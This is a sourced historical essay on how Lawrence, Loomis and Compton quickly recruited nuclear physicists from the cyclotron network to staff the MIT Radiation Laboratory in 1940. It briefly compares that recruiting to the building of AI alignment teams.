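# Recruiting the founding staff of the MIT Radiation Laboratory from nuclear physics, 1940

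## The need for a radar laboratory and the physicists available in 1940

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the main American centre for microwave radar in the Second World War. It opened in November 1940, had about thirty physicists at work by the middle of December, and employed nearly 3,900 people by August 1945. Most of the first thirty came from nuclear physics, where they had spent the 1930s working with cyclotrons and other machines for studying the atomic nucleus, and many knew one another from that work. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, did much of the recruiting, in secret and within a few weeks.

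Three questions about this recruiting apply to any research organization that starts from a small circle: how he and his colleagues found these people, what they wanted them for, and how far the first choices determined who was hired later. People who build AI alignment teams (groups whose research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) face the same questions today.

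The founders of the MIT laboratory borrowed its name from the Radiation Laboratory that Lawrence already ran at the University of California (hereafter the Berkeley laboratory). They wanted outsiders to mistake their radar work for another nuclear physics project. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the radar laboratory's post-war successor, nuclear physics then seemed too immature to affect the war.

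### Radar and the missing tube

Radar measures the distance to an object by timing an echo. A transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and the object scatters a little of it back to a receiver. Radio waves travel 328 yards in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so an echo that arrives after one microsecond comes from an object 164 yards away. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, a history of American war research, wrote that wartime circuits could measure times as short as a thirtieth of a microsecond, which gives the distance to an aircraft twenty miles away to within about five yards. After each pulse, the transmitter must wait for the echo to return before sending another, roughly 2,000 microseconds for a range of 200 miles.

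A radar operator finds a target's direction by swinging the beam and noting the angle at which the echo is strongest, so a narrow beam gives a more precise direction than a wide one. The beam's width depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, which is the main reason to use short waves. British physicists had a working set at a wavelength of a metre and a half. At ten centimetres, they could form the same beam with an antenna one-fifteenth as wide, small enough to fit in a fighter.

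The other problem with using long waves in aircraft was reflection from the ground. An airborne radar set working at metre wavelengths could not detect anything farther away than the aircraft's own height, because the reflection from the land or sea below swamped echoes from beyond that distance (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, *The Cavity Magnetron*, 2013). A night fighter at 10,000 feet could therefore search out to only about two miles.

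Everybody working on radar understood this by 1940, but they lacked transmitting power. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power if nothing else changes. Blanchard and colleagues give the British requirement as at least one kilowatt at about ten centimetres. The best American source at that wavelength, a tube called the klystron, produced about one watt.

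Ordinary radio tubes produced little power at very short wavelengths. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) lists the reasons tube designers gave: the time an electron takes to cross between electrodes, the inductance of the connecting leads, and the capacitance between the electrodes. At a high enough frequency, the voltage reverses before the electron arrives. Designers shrank the tubes, with gaps as small as five thousandths of an inch, but the power stayed low.

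The cavity magnetron uses the electrons' travel, otherwise a drawback, to sustain oscillations. A cathode runs down the middle of a metal block with a ring of hollow chambers cut into it. A high voltage pulls electrons outward while a magnetic field bends their paths into spirals. As the electrons sweep past the openings, they keep each chamber oscillating at a frequency that depends on its dimensions, much as a bottle sounds a note when someone blows across the neck. The block can be fairly large, so it can handle a lot of power.

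John Randall and Henry Boot got 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres from a cavity magnetron at Birmingham University on 21 February 1940. Their laboratory device was sealed with wax and permanently attached to a vacuum pump. Engineers at the British General Electric Company's Wembley laboratories turned it into a sealed, pulsed tube with a permanent magnet. According to the IET, the British engineering institution, they tested the prototype on 29 June. Physicists in several other countries had worked on similar tubes, and Blanchard and colleagues object to calling the magnetron simply a British invention, though they accept that Birmingham had the first high-power version that a factory could easily copy.

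After the fall of France, Winston Churchill approved a mission under Henry Tizard, a government scientific adviser, to offer British technical secrets to the United States in the hope of using American laboratories and factories. Two members of the Tizard Mission, the radar physicist Edward Bowen and the nuclear physicist John Cockcroft, showed the magnetron to the Americans in September 1940.

Accounts disagree about when the Americans first saw the cavity magnetron. Some say Bowen produced it on 19 September, Baxter puts the first showing on the weekend of 28 and 29 September, and Brittain dates the first American demonstration to 6 October, at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Americans probably saw the device and heard about it in September, then first saw it run in October. The Bell test gave about 15 kilowatts at ten centimetres, though Blanchard and colleagues put that model's output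 at 10 kilowatts. Either figure is at least ten thousand times the klystron's one watt.

### The Microwave Committee and Alfred Loomis

The Americans barely had an organization ready to receive it. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, won President Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that would contract for military research. Harvard president James Conant and MIT president Karl Compton joined him on the committee. Compton took charge of detection devices and promptly set up a section on microwaves, known as the Microwave Committee.

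Baxter lists the committee's original members. Five came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Sperry Gyroscope, the Radio Corporation of America, General Electric and Westinghouse. Edward Bowles of MIT was secretary. Lawrence, from Berkeley, was the only member who ran a nuclear physics laboratory. The chairman was Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer and banker who had funded his own entry into physics.

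During the summer the members reviewed the Army's and Navy's work on radio detection and decided that microwaves would do better, but they had no suitable tube. The British then brought one and urged the NDRC to specialize in microwaves, to start with an airborne set for night fighters, and to found a large laboratory with scientists and engineers from both universities and industry, as Britain had done three times.

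The NDRC could contract with others to run laboratories but had no authority to run them itself. Its members considered the Carnegie Institution, an airfield in Washington, space at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and MIT. Baxter reports that they preferred MIT because an educational institution could assemble academic scientists more easily than a company could, and because MIT was near the sea and an airport and had nearly twenty staff who already worked on microwaves. Since MIT had these staff, the later choice of nuclear physicists was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. On 18 October 1940 the committee voted unanimously for MIT.

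Most of what is known about Loomis as a patron comes from *Alfred Lee Loomis*, an affectionate memoir by Luis Alvarez, a young Berkeley physicist who became his friend for thirty-five years. Loomis was born in 1887 and trained as a lawyer. During the First World War he tested artillery, invented an instrument for measuring the speed of shells, and befriended the physicist Robert Wood. In the 1920s he and his brother-in-law made a fortune financing electric utilities.

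Loomis used some of his money to buy a stone mansion at Tuxedo Park, outside New York, and fitted it out as a laboratory. The laboratory produced 66 scientific papers between 1927 and 1937, on ultrasound, spectra, precise clocks and brain waves. He held conferences there for visiting Europeans such as James Franck, and sent a private train for the guests. During the Depression, he paid the *Physical Review*'s publication charges for physicists who could not afford them, identified only as an "anonymous friend" of the American Physical Society.

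In 1939 Loomis bought klystrons from Sperry and had his laboratory build a microwave radar around them, one of only two microwave sets in the country by Alvarez's count. It sent out continuous waves, worked on the same principle as a police speed detector, and could detect aeroplanes. Loomis scrapped it after showing it to the founders of the Radiation Laboratory in the winter of 1940. Alvarez says none of them had seen a working radar before.

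Loomis's other new interest was Lawrence, who wanted a cyclotron with a magnet 184 inches across, far larger than any before it. Loomis went to Berkeley to help him raise the money. He sought out the junior staff and asked what they were working on and what they planned to do next. He also talked physics with Alvarez during office hours, which students seldom attended. He spent days calculating whether aluminium windings would be cheaper than copper, and he gathered support among senior scientists so that the Rockefeller Foundation would not have to judge between rival claims.

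The foundation agreed in the spring of 1940. Alvarez remembered the sum as $2.5 million, but Berkeley Lab, the successor to Lawrence's laboratory, gives $1.4 million. Loomis then took Lawrence to New York to bargain for the copper, and telephoned the chairman of U.S. Steel about the iron. Loomis, the chairman of the Microwave Committee, had therefore already learned a good deal about cyclotrons and the people who ran them without any official search for talent.

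### How a cyclotron works and what its builders had to learn

A cyclotron accelerates a charged particle with many small pushes instead of one large one. The particle starts near the centre of a flat vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet, which bends its path into a circle. The tank contains hollow D-shaped electrodes called dees. A voltage pulls the particle forward each time it crosses the edge of a dee, and reverses every half-turn so that the next pull is also forward. As the particle speeds up, its path widens, and after many turns it reaches the rim.

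The scheme depends on the timing, which turns out to be easy. A particle of charge q and mass m, moving at speed v across a magnetic field B, feels a force qvB. Holding it on a circle of radius r takes a force mv²/r. Setting the two equal gives v/r = qB/m, and so the number of turns a second, v/(2πr), equals qB/(2πm). The radius has dropped out. A faster particle travels a longer circle in the same time, and one oscillator at one steady frequency can push it all the way. (At very high speeds relativity spoils this, because the particle's effective mass grows.)

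In a moderate field of 5,000 gauss, the frequency for the ions Lawrence had in mind is about four million cycles a second. According to Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science*, the oscillator tubes and circuits that the radio industry had developed in the 1920s could produce this frequency, and Lawrence, a skilled radio amateur, knew how to use them. He and his student Stanley Livingston reported the first successful machine in January 1931. It accelerated ions to 80,000 electron volts within 4.5 centimetres of the centre, over at least forty turns with two pushes in each.

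The first skill cyclotron builders needed was therefore high-power radio. Livingston and David Sloan, whom Lawrence had recruited from General Electric, built an oscillator with a water-cooled tube that put 50,000 volts on the electrodes at up to 20 million cycles a second. For the 184-inch machine, Lawrence talked of one or two million volts. These transmitters were powerful, but they did not produce microwaves. Twenty million cycles a second corresponds to a wavelength of fifteen metres, and ten-centimetre radar runs at 150 times that frequency.

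Keeping air out of the tank was a second skill. The atmosphere pressed on the iron lid with a force of 30 tons. Lawrence distrusted rubber gaskets, so his staff sealed the joints with wax, which cracked under the strain. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* reports that finding a leak could take hours and sometimes days, and that the staff named each leak after whoever found it ("Luie's leak" was presumably Alvarez's). Rubber seals came into use with the 37-inch cyclotron in 1937. Randall and Boot's first magnetron also used wax and a pump, so it would have looked familiar to any of Lawrence's staff.

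A nuclear physicist also had to detect what the beam did to a target. A particle entering a counter produces a brief electrical pulse, which circuits must amplify and record before the next one arrives. Of all the skills used in cyclotron work, this is the closest to radar, and Berkeley was weak at it for years. In 1932 the laboratory had no proper detectors, and Lawrence had to ask Donald Cooksey, an instrument maker from Yale, to build some. Two years later the French couple Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie discovered artificial radioactivity. The Berkeley cyclotron had already been making far stronger radioactive material, but the staff had not set up their counters to register it. Lawrence's group repeated the discovery within half an hour of reading about it.

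Some physicists first worked with pulses in radio research. In 1925 Merle Tuve and Gregory Breit at the Carnegie Institution measured the height of the ionosphere, the layer of charged air that reflects radio waves, by sending up radio pulses and timing the echoes, the same method radar uses. Tuve later built particle accelerators.

Finally, cyclotron work taught physicists to work in a crew. Until 1936, two-man crews ran the Berkeley machine in two shifts a day, and every Monday the staff signed up for the hours they wanted. Most crew members were physicists who had helped build the cyclotron and ran their own experiments on it. By July 1937 it was running around the clock, largely to make radioactive isotopes for biologists, and William Brobeck, a mechanical engineer, had introduced the staff to preventive maintenance. According to Berkeley Lab, the demands of running the machine had begun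 to wear on people and may have caused them to miss discoveries.

### The nuclear physics network

Few Americans had this experience. A national survey in 1941 counted 6,800 physicists, 57,800 electrical engineers and 2,570 radio engineers in the United States. Baxter warns that the figures relied on people's own estimates of their abilities and included thousands who were not qualified for research. Only a small part of the 6,800 physicists had built accelerators, and a large share of those had some connection with Berkeley.

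The Depression helped to produce this pattern, in which people came to Berkeley, learned to work with the cyclotron, and left to build one somewhere else. Universities and industrial laboratories had frozen hiring, so Lawrence could staff his laboratory with graduate students, junior faculty, holders of outside fellowships, new PhDs who would accept almost any pay, and a few guests wealthy enough to work unpaid.

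Livingston built cyclotrons at Cornell and then at MIT. By 1936 others were under construction at Columbia, Princeton, Purdue, Chicago, Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Rochester, and Harvard, Indiana and Washington University in St. Louis followed. Berkeley Lab claims in its own history that almost every cyclotron laboratory in the world in 1939 had a direct tie to Lawrence's. The lab has reason to emphasise its own role, but the details are specific enough to be persuasive. Japanese physicists copied the Berkeley machine down to its makeshift repairs, and Joliot in Paris tried to build one alone, got the magnet wrong, and had to ask Berkeley for help.

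A cyclotron builder might thus know others through a shared apprenticeship, a borrowed design, or letters about a lost beam. Here, "the nuclear physics network" means these ties, which also reached across the Atlantic. British visitors to Berkeley went home to build cyclotrons at Cambridge, Liverpool and Birmingham, and Randall and Boot worked in Mark Oliphant's laboratory at Birmingham. Cockcroft, who helped carry their magnetron to Washington, had split lithium atoms with accelerated protons in 1932. Alvarez later wrote that members of the British mission recommended nuclear physicists for the new laboratory.

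The network's most senior members had ties to the people who would organize American war research. The Department of Energy's *Berkeley Meeting* reproduces a photograph, taken at Berkeley on 29 March 1940, of Lawrence, Arthur Compton (the Chicago physicist, Karl's brother), Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Loomis. They had met about the 184-inch cyclotron, and nothing suggests that anyone there was planning a radar laboratory. But by the autumn, five of the six were on the NDRC or its Microwave Committee.

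Lawrence was the only one who belonged fully to both groups. He sat on the committee that wanted a laboratory, and he had trained, advised or corresponded with many of the physicists who might staff it. He could therefore act as a broker, proposing candidates to an employer and vouching for them. The committee needed a broker quickly, because the first radar echoes came eleven weeks after it voted for a laboratory.

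| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 1940 | Roosevelt approves Bush's plan for the NDRC, which comes into being on 27 June |
| Summer 1940 | Compton sets up the Microwave Committee under Loomis; its members survey Army and Navy radar |
| Late August to early September | The Tizard Mission reaches Washington |
| 19 to 29 September | Bowen and Cockcroft show the magnetron to the Microwave Committee |
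| 6 October | Bell Telephone Laboratories runs the magnetron |
| 18 October | The Microwave Committee votes for a laboratory at MIT |
| 25 October | The NDRC approves the contract, with $455,000 to start |
| 30 October | Loomis and Compton brief recruits at a luncheon during a nuclear physics conference |
| 10 to 11 November | Work begins at the Radiation Laboratory |
| Mid-December | About thirty physicists are at work |
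| 4 January 1941 | The first set, on an MIT roof, picks up echoes from the Boston skyline |

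## What the committee records show about recruitment, October to December 1940

The official record of autumn 1940 consists mostly of votes, contracts and dates. To learn about the people involved, historians have had to rely on later accounts, many of them by insiders.

Irvin Stewart, executive secretary of both the NDRC and its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), published an administrative history of the two in 1948. John Burchard's book, also from 1948, was MIT's account of its own war work. Baxter's Pulitzer-winning book was the OSRD's popular history. Henry Guerlac was closest to the laboratory. According to the American Institute of Physics catalogue, he wrote *Radar in World War II* as the laboratory's own historian. According to The Scientist's review, *Detecting Radar's Development*, the book took some forty years to appear because some inventors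 feared for their patents, and until 1987 readers could find the text only as loose pages in a few libraries. Robert Buderi wrote *The Invention That Changed the World* (1996) as an outsider, but more than fifty years after the events.

### From Tuxedo Park to a contract

The NDRC needed permission from the Army and Navy to exchange secrets with the British. The Army agreed on 12 September and the Navy on 16 September. On 28 and 29 September, members of the British mission joined the Microwave Committee as Loomis's guests at Tuxedo Park, where they decided that an airborne radar set for night fighters would come first. The other early projects were a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns accurately and a navigation system for aircraft.

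The committee concluded that it needed a central laboratory staffed by research physicists. This plan was narrower than the British advice, which had included engineers and people from industry. The 1941 survey counted more than eight electrical engineers for every physicist, so a shortage of engineers cannot explain the change.

More likely, the companies needed their own engineers. Five of the committee's members came from firms that could expect to develop and manufacture radar equipment, and those firms would lose any engineers who moved to MIT. The committee had also just seen a university physics department produce a tube that industrial designers had failed to make. Physicists at Berkeley had been working on the same problem. In the late 1930s David Sloan developed the resnatron, a generator of centimetre waves, and Loomis took a particular interest in it once he became chairman, according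 to *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992), a history written at Los Alamos. The magnetron then proved better, but Loomis had already seen that cyclotron builders could work on microwaves.

The committee first tried to put the laboratory at Bolling Field in Washington. According to Burchard, the plan changed because the NDRC had no authority to run a laboratory itself. Bush and the committee then separately surveyed possible hosts, and both settled on MIT. On 17 October they got Karl Compton's agreement. Compton was president of MIT, which would receive the money, and also head of the NDRC division that would supervise the work. He had reservations and took no part in the formal decision. The committee voted on 18 October.

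Guerlac dates the NDRC's approval of the contract to 25 October, though some accounts say the laboratory was founded on 24 October. The initial budget of $455,000 was about a third of what the Rockefeller Foundation had promised for the 184-inch cyclotron, by Berkeley Lab's figure. It would have been generous for a few dozen physicists, and it suggests that nobody was yet planning for thousands of employees.

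### Lawrence and the choice of a director

The conference where many of the first recruits heard about the laboratory opened only ten days after the committee's vote, so whoever did the recruiting had to start from names he already knew.

Lawrence, a member of the committee, handled the recruiting. According to Seidel, Loomis enlisted him in the radar effort. Lawrence recruited Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez from his own staff and looked to other cyclotron laboratories for more people. The committee could not advertise a secret laboratory, so it depended heavily on Lawrence's memory and judgement.

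Lawrence declined to direct the laboratory. His reasons have to be inferred, but the obvious one is the 184-inch cyclotron. According to Seidel, a crash programme to build it was already in prospect when the war intervened. Directing a laboratory in Massachusetts would have kept Lawrence away from Berkeley indefinitely, while recruiting for it would take only a few weeks of travel and telephone calls.

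Lawrence approached Lee DuBridge, the 39-year-old head of the cyclotron project at the University of Rochester. DuBridge accepted, and the NDRC appointed him. The two men knew each other through the cyclotron, which DuBridge had built at Lawrence's urging, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The introduction to Caltech Archives' *Lee Alvin DuBridge Oral History Interview* (1981) describes his earlier career. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the photoelectric properties of platinum, became chairman of physics at Rochester in 1934, and took up nuclear physics there. By the autumn of 1938, his cyclotron was producing protons of about five million electron volts, which he later called the highest-energy proton beam in existence at the time. He became dean of the faculty that year.

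Nothing on that list involves microwaves. DuBridge had built a large machine and managed a department, and he had Lawrence's confidence. He had also tried to assemble a staff of physicists once before, according to *Edward Condon* (1968), an American Institute of Physics interview with a theoretical physicist who worked at Westinghouse in 1940. Condon recalled that Westinghouse asked DuBridge in the spring of 1937 to lead its work in atomic physics, and that DuBridge asked his colleagues whether they would come with him. Condon said yes, but quite a few others said no, and DuBridge stayed at Rochester. Westinghouse then asked him whom he had approached, and hired Condon.

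In 1940, physicists of the same generation joined readily. In 1937 DuBridge had asked people to leave universities for a company, whereas the Radiation Laboratory offered war work that a recruit could treat as temporary. DuBridge himself only took leave from Rochester. Condon remembered that the young physicists at Westinghouse were eager to change over and would have felt left out otherwise. Lawrence and DuBridge reached people so fast through their contacts, but the 1937 episode suggests that many of those people would have refused without the war.

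The one clue to what Lawrence wanted in a director dates from two years later. Seidel quotes DuBridge's recollection that Lawrence was appalled when the Army chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Lawrence did not tell DuBridge why. McMillan, who had worked with both Lawrence and Oppenheimer, thought Lawrence was a practical man with little sympathy for a dreamer like him. If so, DuBridge's cyclotron and his years as an administrator would have mattered more to Lawrence than any knowledge of radar. This is plausible, but it rests on a remark about a different man and a different laboratory.

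### The conference at MIT

The physicists Lawrence wanted were about to gather at MIT anyway. *Conference on Applied Nuclear Physics* (1940), the printed notice of the meeting, gives the dates as 28 October to 2 November and lists the American Institute of Physics as the sponsor, with MIT's cooperation. Scientists in other fields had begun to use the products of nuclear physics, chiefly radioactive isotopes as tracers, and the organizers wanted to bring together investigators who worked far apart. Most sessions dealt with biology, chemistry, radiology, geology and metallurgy. Attendance was free and open to anyone who could contribute or benefit, and about 600 people came.

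The organizers asked people to register by 1 October, so they must have planned the meeting before the committee chose MIT, and almost certainly before the weekend at Tuxedo Park. They did not devise it as a cover for recruiting. Loomis and Compton were lucky that several hundred people interested in nuclear physics were coming to the campus just when they needed nuclear physicists.

Lawrence's circle was nevertheless well represented among the nine people who planned the programme, who included Lawrence, DuBridge and Condon. The chairman, Robley Evans of MIT, had spent 1932 to 1934 at the University of California, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Robley D. Evans* (1974). Condon's tie to Lawrence was older, since he had helped persuade Lawrence to leave Yale for Berkeley. As organizers, Lawrence and DuBridge would have had a good idea of who was coming, or could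 easily have found out.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that people at the conference noticed a great emphasis on microwaves that year, and many private meetings. The printed programme contains no session on microwaves at all. The emphasis must have come from what Loomis and Bowles, the Microwave Committee's secretary, added to it: visits to MIT laboratories and special seminars on microwave technique. These would have let a cyclotron builder see the equipment and ask questions without anybody mentioning a new laboratory. They may also have shown Loomis and Bowles who took an interest, though there is no evidence that they used them that way. (Lincoln Laboratory also calls the conference an annual event. The notice gives no hint of a series.)

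Condon recalled that from time to time during the sessions, Compton would look in at the door and summon someone to his office, where he explained in strict secrecy what the laboratory was for and asked the man to join. Condon thought that this was how they found the first dozen or fifteen people. His account is valuable because he helped organize the conference and was one of those Compton called out. But he was speaking twenty-eight years later, and he placed the 1940 election ten days or two weeks after the conference, when it fell three days after the closing session.

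Buderi describes a larger occasion, a luncheon that Loomis and Compton gave for about two dozen recruits at the Algonquin Club in Boston on Wednesday 30 October. The printed programme suggests that Wednesday was convenient because there was a single general session in the morning, on producing isotopes and penetrating radiation, and another in the afternoon, on measuring them, with lunch in between. These subjects were the closest to the work of people who built cyclotrons and particle counters. On every other day at least some of the sessions ran in parallel, so physicists interested in different applications would have been in different rooms.

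Condon's dozen or fifteen and Buderi's two dozen need not conflict. Compton may have spoken to some people privately and met others for the first time at lunch, or Condon may have known of only part of the group. Either way, Loomis and Compton invited roughly one in twenty-five of the people at the conference. According to Lincoln Laboratory, the core of the staff had signed up by the time the conference ended.

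### Secrecy and the laboratory's name

The guests at the Algonquin Club signed secrecy agreements before Loomis and Compton gave them the details of the mission. This protected the magnetron, but the physicists had to promise silence before they could judge the work, with little to go on except who had invited them. Compton was the president of MIT and a well-known physicist, and many of the guests knew Lawrence personally, which made the request easier to accept than it would have been from a stranger.

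The secrecy also put the recruits in an awkward position with their employers. Condon said he had to be careful even when explaining the work to Westinghouse's management, and that the company was less eager than he was to switch from general research to war projects. He told a group of vice presidents that microwave equipment would soon bring in orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They smiled, but by his account Westinghouse had $300 million in such orders within about a year.

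The name "Radiation Laboratory", borrowed from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, helped disguise the work from outsiders. Seidel calls it an "honorific obfuscation" because it also honored Lawrence. Hiring nuclear physicists made the disguise more convincing. An outsider who noticed cyclotron builders leaving Rochester, Berkeley and Harvard for MIT would have seen them join a laboratory named after the most famous cyclotron laboratory in the world, at an institution that already had a cyclotron. The name would have looked odd if the committee had hired mainly radio engineers.

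Physicists had known about uranium fission since early 1939, and Condon remembered a good deal of classified talk about a bomb project by the summer of 1940. He was disappointed that nobody asked him to join it. Lincoln Laboratory's explanation of the cover name, that nuclear physics seemed too immature to matter in the war, therefore needs some qualification. The name hid the radar work, but a spy who took it at face value and knew about fission might have concluded that MIT was working on something important.

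### From the luncheon to the first thirty

The recruits went home to vote on Tuesday 5 November and began to arrive the following weekend, before DuBridge did. Condon recalled that a group of them took a long walk around Walden Pond, got very excited talking about the work, and sent DuBridge a rather critical telegram telling him to come at once. Looking back, Condon thought DuBridge had been sensible to spend a few days settling his affairs before starting a job that would take years.

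Guerlac puts the first group meeting on Monday 11 November, in Room 4-133, part of a guarded space of about 10,000 square feet just off MIT's main corridor. The physicists divided the work into seven sections, which mostly followed the parts of a radar set:

- pulse modulators, which feed the magnetron short bursts of high voltage
- transmitter tubes
- antennas
- receivers
- cathode-ray tubes, which display the echoes
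- klystrons, too weak to transmit with but useful inside a receiver
- theory

An eighth section had to make the pieces work together.

DuBridge later said that the laboratory never kept to a rigid chart and that "the organization was built around the men available" (quoted in Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory*, 2022). The November plan seems closer to the reverse, since a radar set needs a modulator and a receiver no matter who is available to build them. DuBridge was probably thinking of who led each group and of how the laboratory changed as it grew. Still, his remark fits the way Lawrence recruited. The first people agreed to come before anyone had assigned them a section, so Lawrence could look for able experimenters rather than fill particular posts.

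By the middle of December about thirty physicists were at work, and the laboratory had a wooden penthouse on the roof of MIT's Building 6 for its first set. The American Institute of Physics also gives thirty as the size of the initial staff. Comparing this total with the two dozen at the luncheon does not show how many people accepted, because some of those Compton approached never moved to MIT. Condon stayed with his company and started a microwave programme there, using the young research fellows he had hired for nuclear physics and other basic research. Other recruits joined in the weeks after the conference, among them Isidor Rabi of Columbia, who brought two younger colleagues with him. Calculating an acceptance rate would require the names of everyone invited, and the published accounts mainly name people who joined.

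The same gap makes it hard to judge how Lawrence chose recruits. Seidel says that Lawrence drew on accelerator builders and names several he picked, but not whom he considered and dropped, or why he preferred one cyclotron builder to another. These accounts of the recruiting are almost entirely about physicists from elsewhere, and they do not explain how MIT's own microwave staff fared beside the newcomers.

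Part of the explanation may be that much of this selection was never written down. Lawrence could settle a name in a conversation with Alfred Loomis, and Compton made his offers in person. The laboratory's first senior administrator responsible for personnel, the Illinois physicist Wheeler Loomis (no relation to Alfred), did not arrive until January 1941, when the first thirty staff were already at work. The OSRD did make a large effort to document its work at the end of the war. The preface to the *Radiation Laboratory Series*, the books in which the staff published their methods, mentions summary reports, technical monographs and detailed histories of each field. These were all organized around technical work, so there would have been no reason to name a physicist whom Lawrence had passed over in October 1940.

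## What the recruits remembered about being asked

We know what Lawrence and Compton offered mainly from the recollections of people who accepted. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) interviewed several of them in the 1960s and 1970s. The interviewers asked about the recruits' whole careers in physics, of which radar was only one part.

### Kenneth Bainbridge

Kenneth Bainbridge heard about radar before the laboratory had a site. He had led the construction of Harvard's cyclotron and already knew most of the people who would recruit him. He had taken his doctorate at Princeton while Karl Compton taught there, and had met Cockcroft during a year at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, England. When Harvard decided to build a cyclotron, Lawrence sent him the drawings of Berkeley's 37-inch machine.

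In AIP's *Interview of Kenneth Bainbridge* (1977), Bainbridge recalled that Cockcroft cabled him from Halifax in September 1940 to say he would be passing through Boston. Bainbridge came down from New Hampshire and got a couple of minutes with him on the train, but Cockcroft would not discuss the war. Later Bainbridge spent an evening with Lawrence and the British group at Alfred Loomis's house in Dedham, outside Boston. Then, in late September, Lawrence stopped at Harvard, asked Bainbridge to walk round the Yard with him, and told him about radar.

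About a week later Compton telephoned Bainbridge and told him to come to Washington, without explaining why. Bainbridge objected that he had no security clearance, but Compton said he had one. Bainbridge explained that in those days Bush, Compton and Conant cleared people they had known for years and thought loyal, without waiting six months for an investigation.

The need for security clearance gave the organizers a reason, unrelated to skill, to hire people they knew. If none of the three men could vouch for a physicist, he might still have been waiting for clearance when the laboratory detected its first radar echoes.

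In Washington the group visited the Naval Research Laboratory, where they watched a radar track aircraft from nearly fifty miles away, then saw them land through the window. Bainbridge found it "terrifically exciting". Soon Compton had him looking around MIT for rooms the new laboratory could use, while he was still lecturing at Harvard. His account mentions no point at which he decided to join. He went on a walk, then the trip, then the search for rooms, and by then he was working there.

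Bainbridge had less research to give up than some of the others. He recalled that Harvard had shut down its cyclotron that summer as people drifted into war work. He was mostly teaching, and building experiments for a new physics course about a week ahead of the students.

### Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez

In the autumn of 1940 Edwin McMillan was looking for element 94 by himself, having failed to interest anyone in helping. That spring he and Philip Abelson had identified element 93, neptunium, the first element beyond uranium. Neptunium emits beta particles, and each emission raises an atom's atomic number by one, so neptunium had to be turning into element 94. McMillan had done enough chemistry to be fairly sure the new element was there.

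He was also trying to identify a long-lived isotope of beryllium and planning the power equipment for the 184-inch cyclotron's oscillator when Lawrence asked him and Alvarez to help start the laboratory at MIT.

Lawrence told McMillan the work would take a few months. McMillan "never really believed that", he said in AIP's *Edwin McMillan* (1972), because people who take up war work do not drop it easily. He reached MIT in November. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at Berkeley, soon wrote to ask whether he could take over the search for element 94. They corresponded for about a month, partly to locate notes McMillan had left in Berkeley, and stopped when the subject became secret. Seaborg's group identified the element, plutonium, early in 1941. He and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

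The beryllium work took longer to finish. Samuel Ruben, another Berkeley chemist, kept measuring the samples until he died in a laboratory accident. McMillan wrote up the results after he came home in 1945.

McMillan had not always done what Lawrence wanted. In an earlier session of AIP's interview *Edwin McMillan*, he said he went to Berkeley in December 1932 on a national fellowship and named Lawrence as his supervisor "because of the man". His experiment, a measurement of the proton's magnetism, did not require anything unique to Berkeley. Lawrence kept trying to persuade him to work on the cyclotron, but McMillan kept answering that he wanted to finish his measurement. He gave in only in the spring of 1934, when Otto Stern and Immanuel Estermann had already published the result.

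McMillan once put Lawrence off for more than a year because of an unfinished experiment, yet in 1940 he left a far more promising one at Lawrence's request. His tie to Lawrence had grown stronger in the meantime, but the obvious difference was the war, as it was for the colleagues who had turned DuBridge down in 1937.

He had no particular job waiting for him at MIT. He spent his first weeks trying to invent better tubes for generating microwaves and, by his own account, produced nothing terribly useful. He then worked, also without success, on an electronic switch that would let one antenna both transmit and receive. He was much happier once he took charge of testing equipment in the air, in a decrepit bomber with what he called a string of wild men for pilots.

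Alvarez remembered the terms differently. In AIP's *Interview of Luis Alvarez* (1967), he said that Lawrence recruited only the two of them from Berkeley, and only part-time. As he recalled the plan, physicists would visit MIT to learn the latest techniques, then work on a receiver or a pulse modulator in their own laboratories. He expected to keep teaching and using the cyclotron.

Within a week or two Alvarez and McMillan saw that going home for a few weeks would not work, because the others were moving so fast that anyone who left would come back hopelessly out of date. Alvarez had looked up MIT's nuclear physics seminar to keep up with his field, but he went only once. He had left apparatus at Berkeley for detecting the kick an atom receives when it emits a neutrino, some of which he had built himself, including blowing the glass. A graduate student, Carl Helmholz, finished the experiment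 with Byron Wright, and they put Alvarez's name on the paper in his absence.

Bainbridge told AIP much the same story about the original plan, which he called "a crazy idea". A few key people from each university would study the problem together at MIT, divide it up and take their shares home, leaving a small core behind. He too thought the plan lasted a week or two. He and Alvarez were colleagues and may have discussed it, but their versions differ enough in the details to suggest that each man independently remembered a real plan.

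If so, Lawrence was probably sincere when he told people they would soon be home. The plan would also fit the NDRC's small first budget. But his promise made the job much easier to accept, and it proved wrong almost at once.

### Isidor Rabi and Norman Ramsey

Isidor Rabi of Columbia studied the magnetism of atomic nuclei by sending beams of molecules through magnetic fields, which did not require a cyclotron. His former student Norman Ramsey remembered him as a little critical of Lawrence's taste for big projects. But Rabi knew people in Lawrence's circle. McMillan had worked on molecular beams as a student, and gave Rabi parts of his apparatus because Rabi admired them so much. Bainbridge had met Rabi in 1936.

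Bainbridge recalled that when Rabi arrived, John Slater of MIT suggested putting him in an apartment house that the institute had recently taken over. It was filthy, and the corridor smelled of cabbage. Bainbridge apologized, promised something better the next day, and moved him to the Commander Hotel, where McMillan also lived. MIT later opened a housing office, and the recruits sent for their families.

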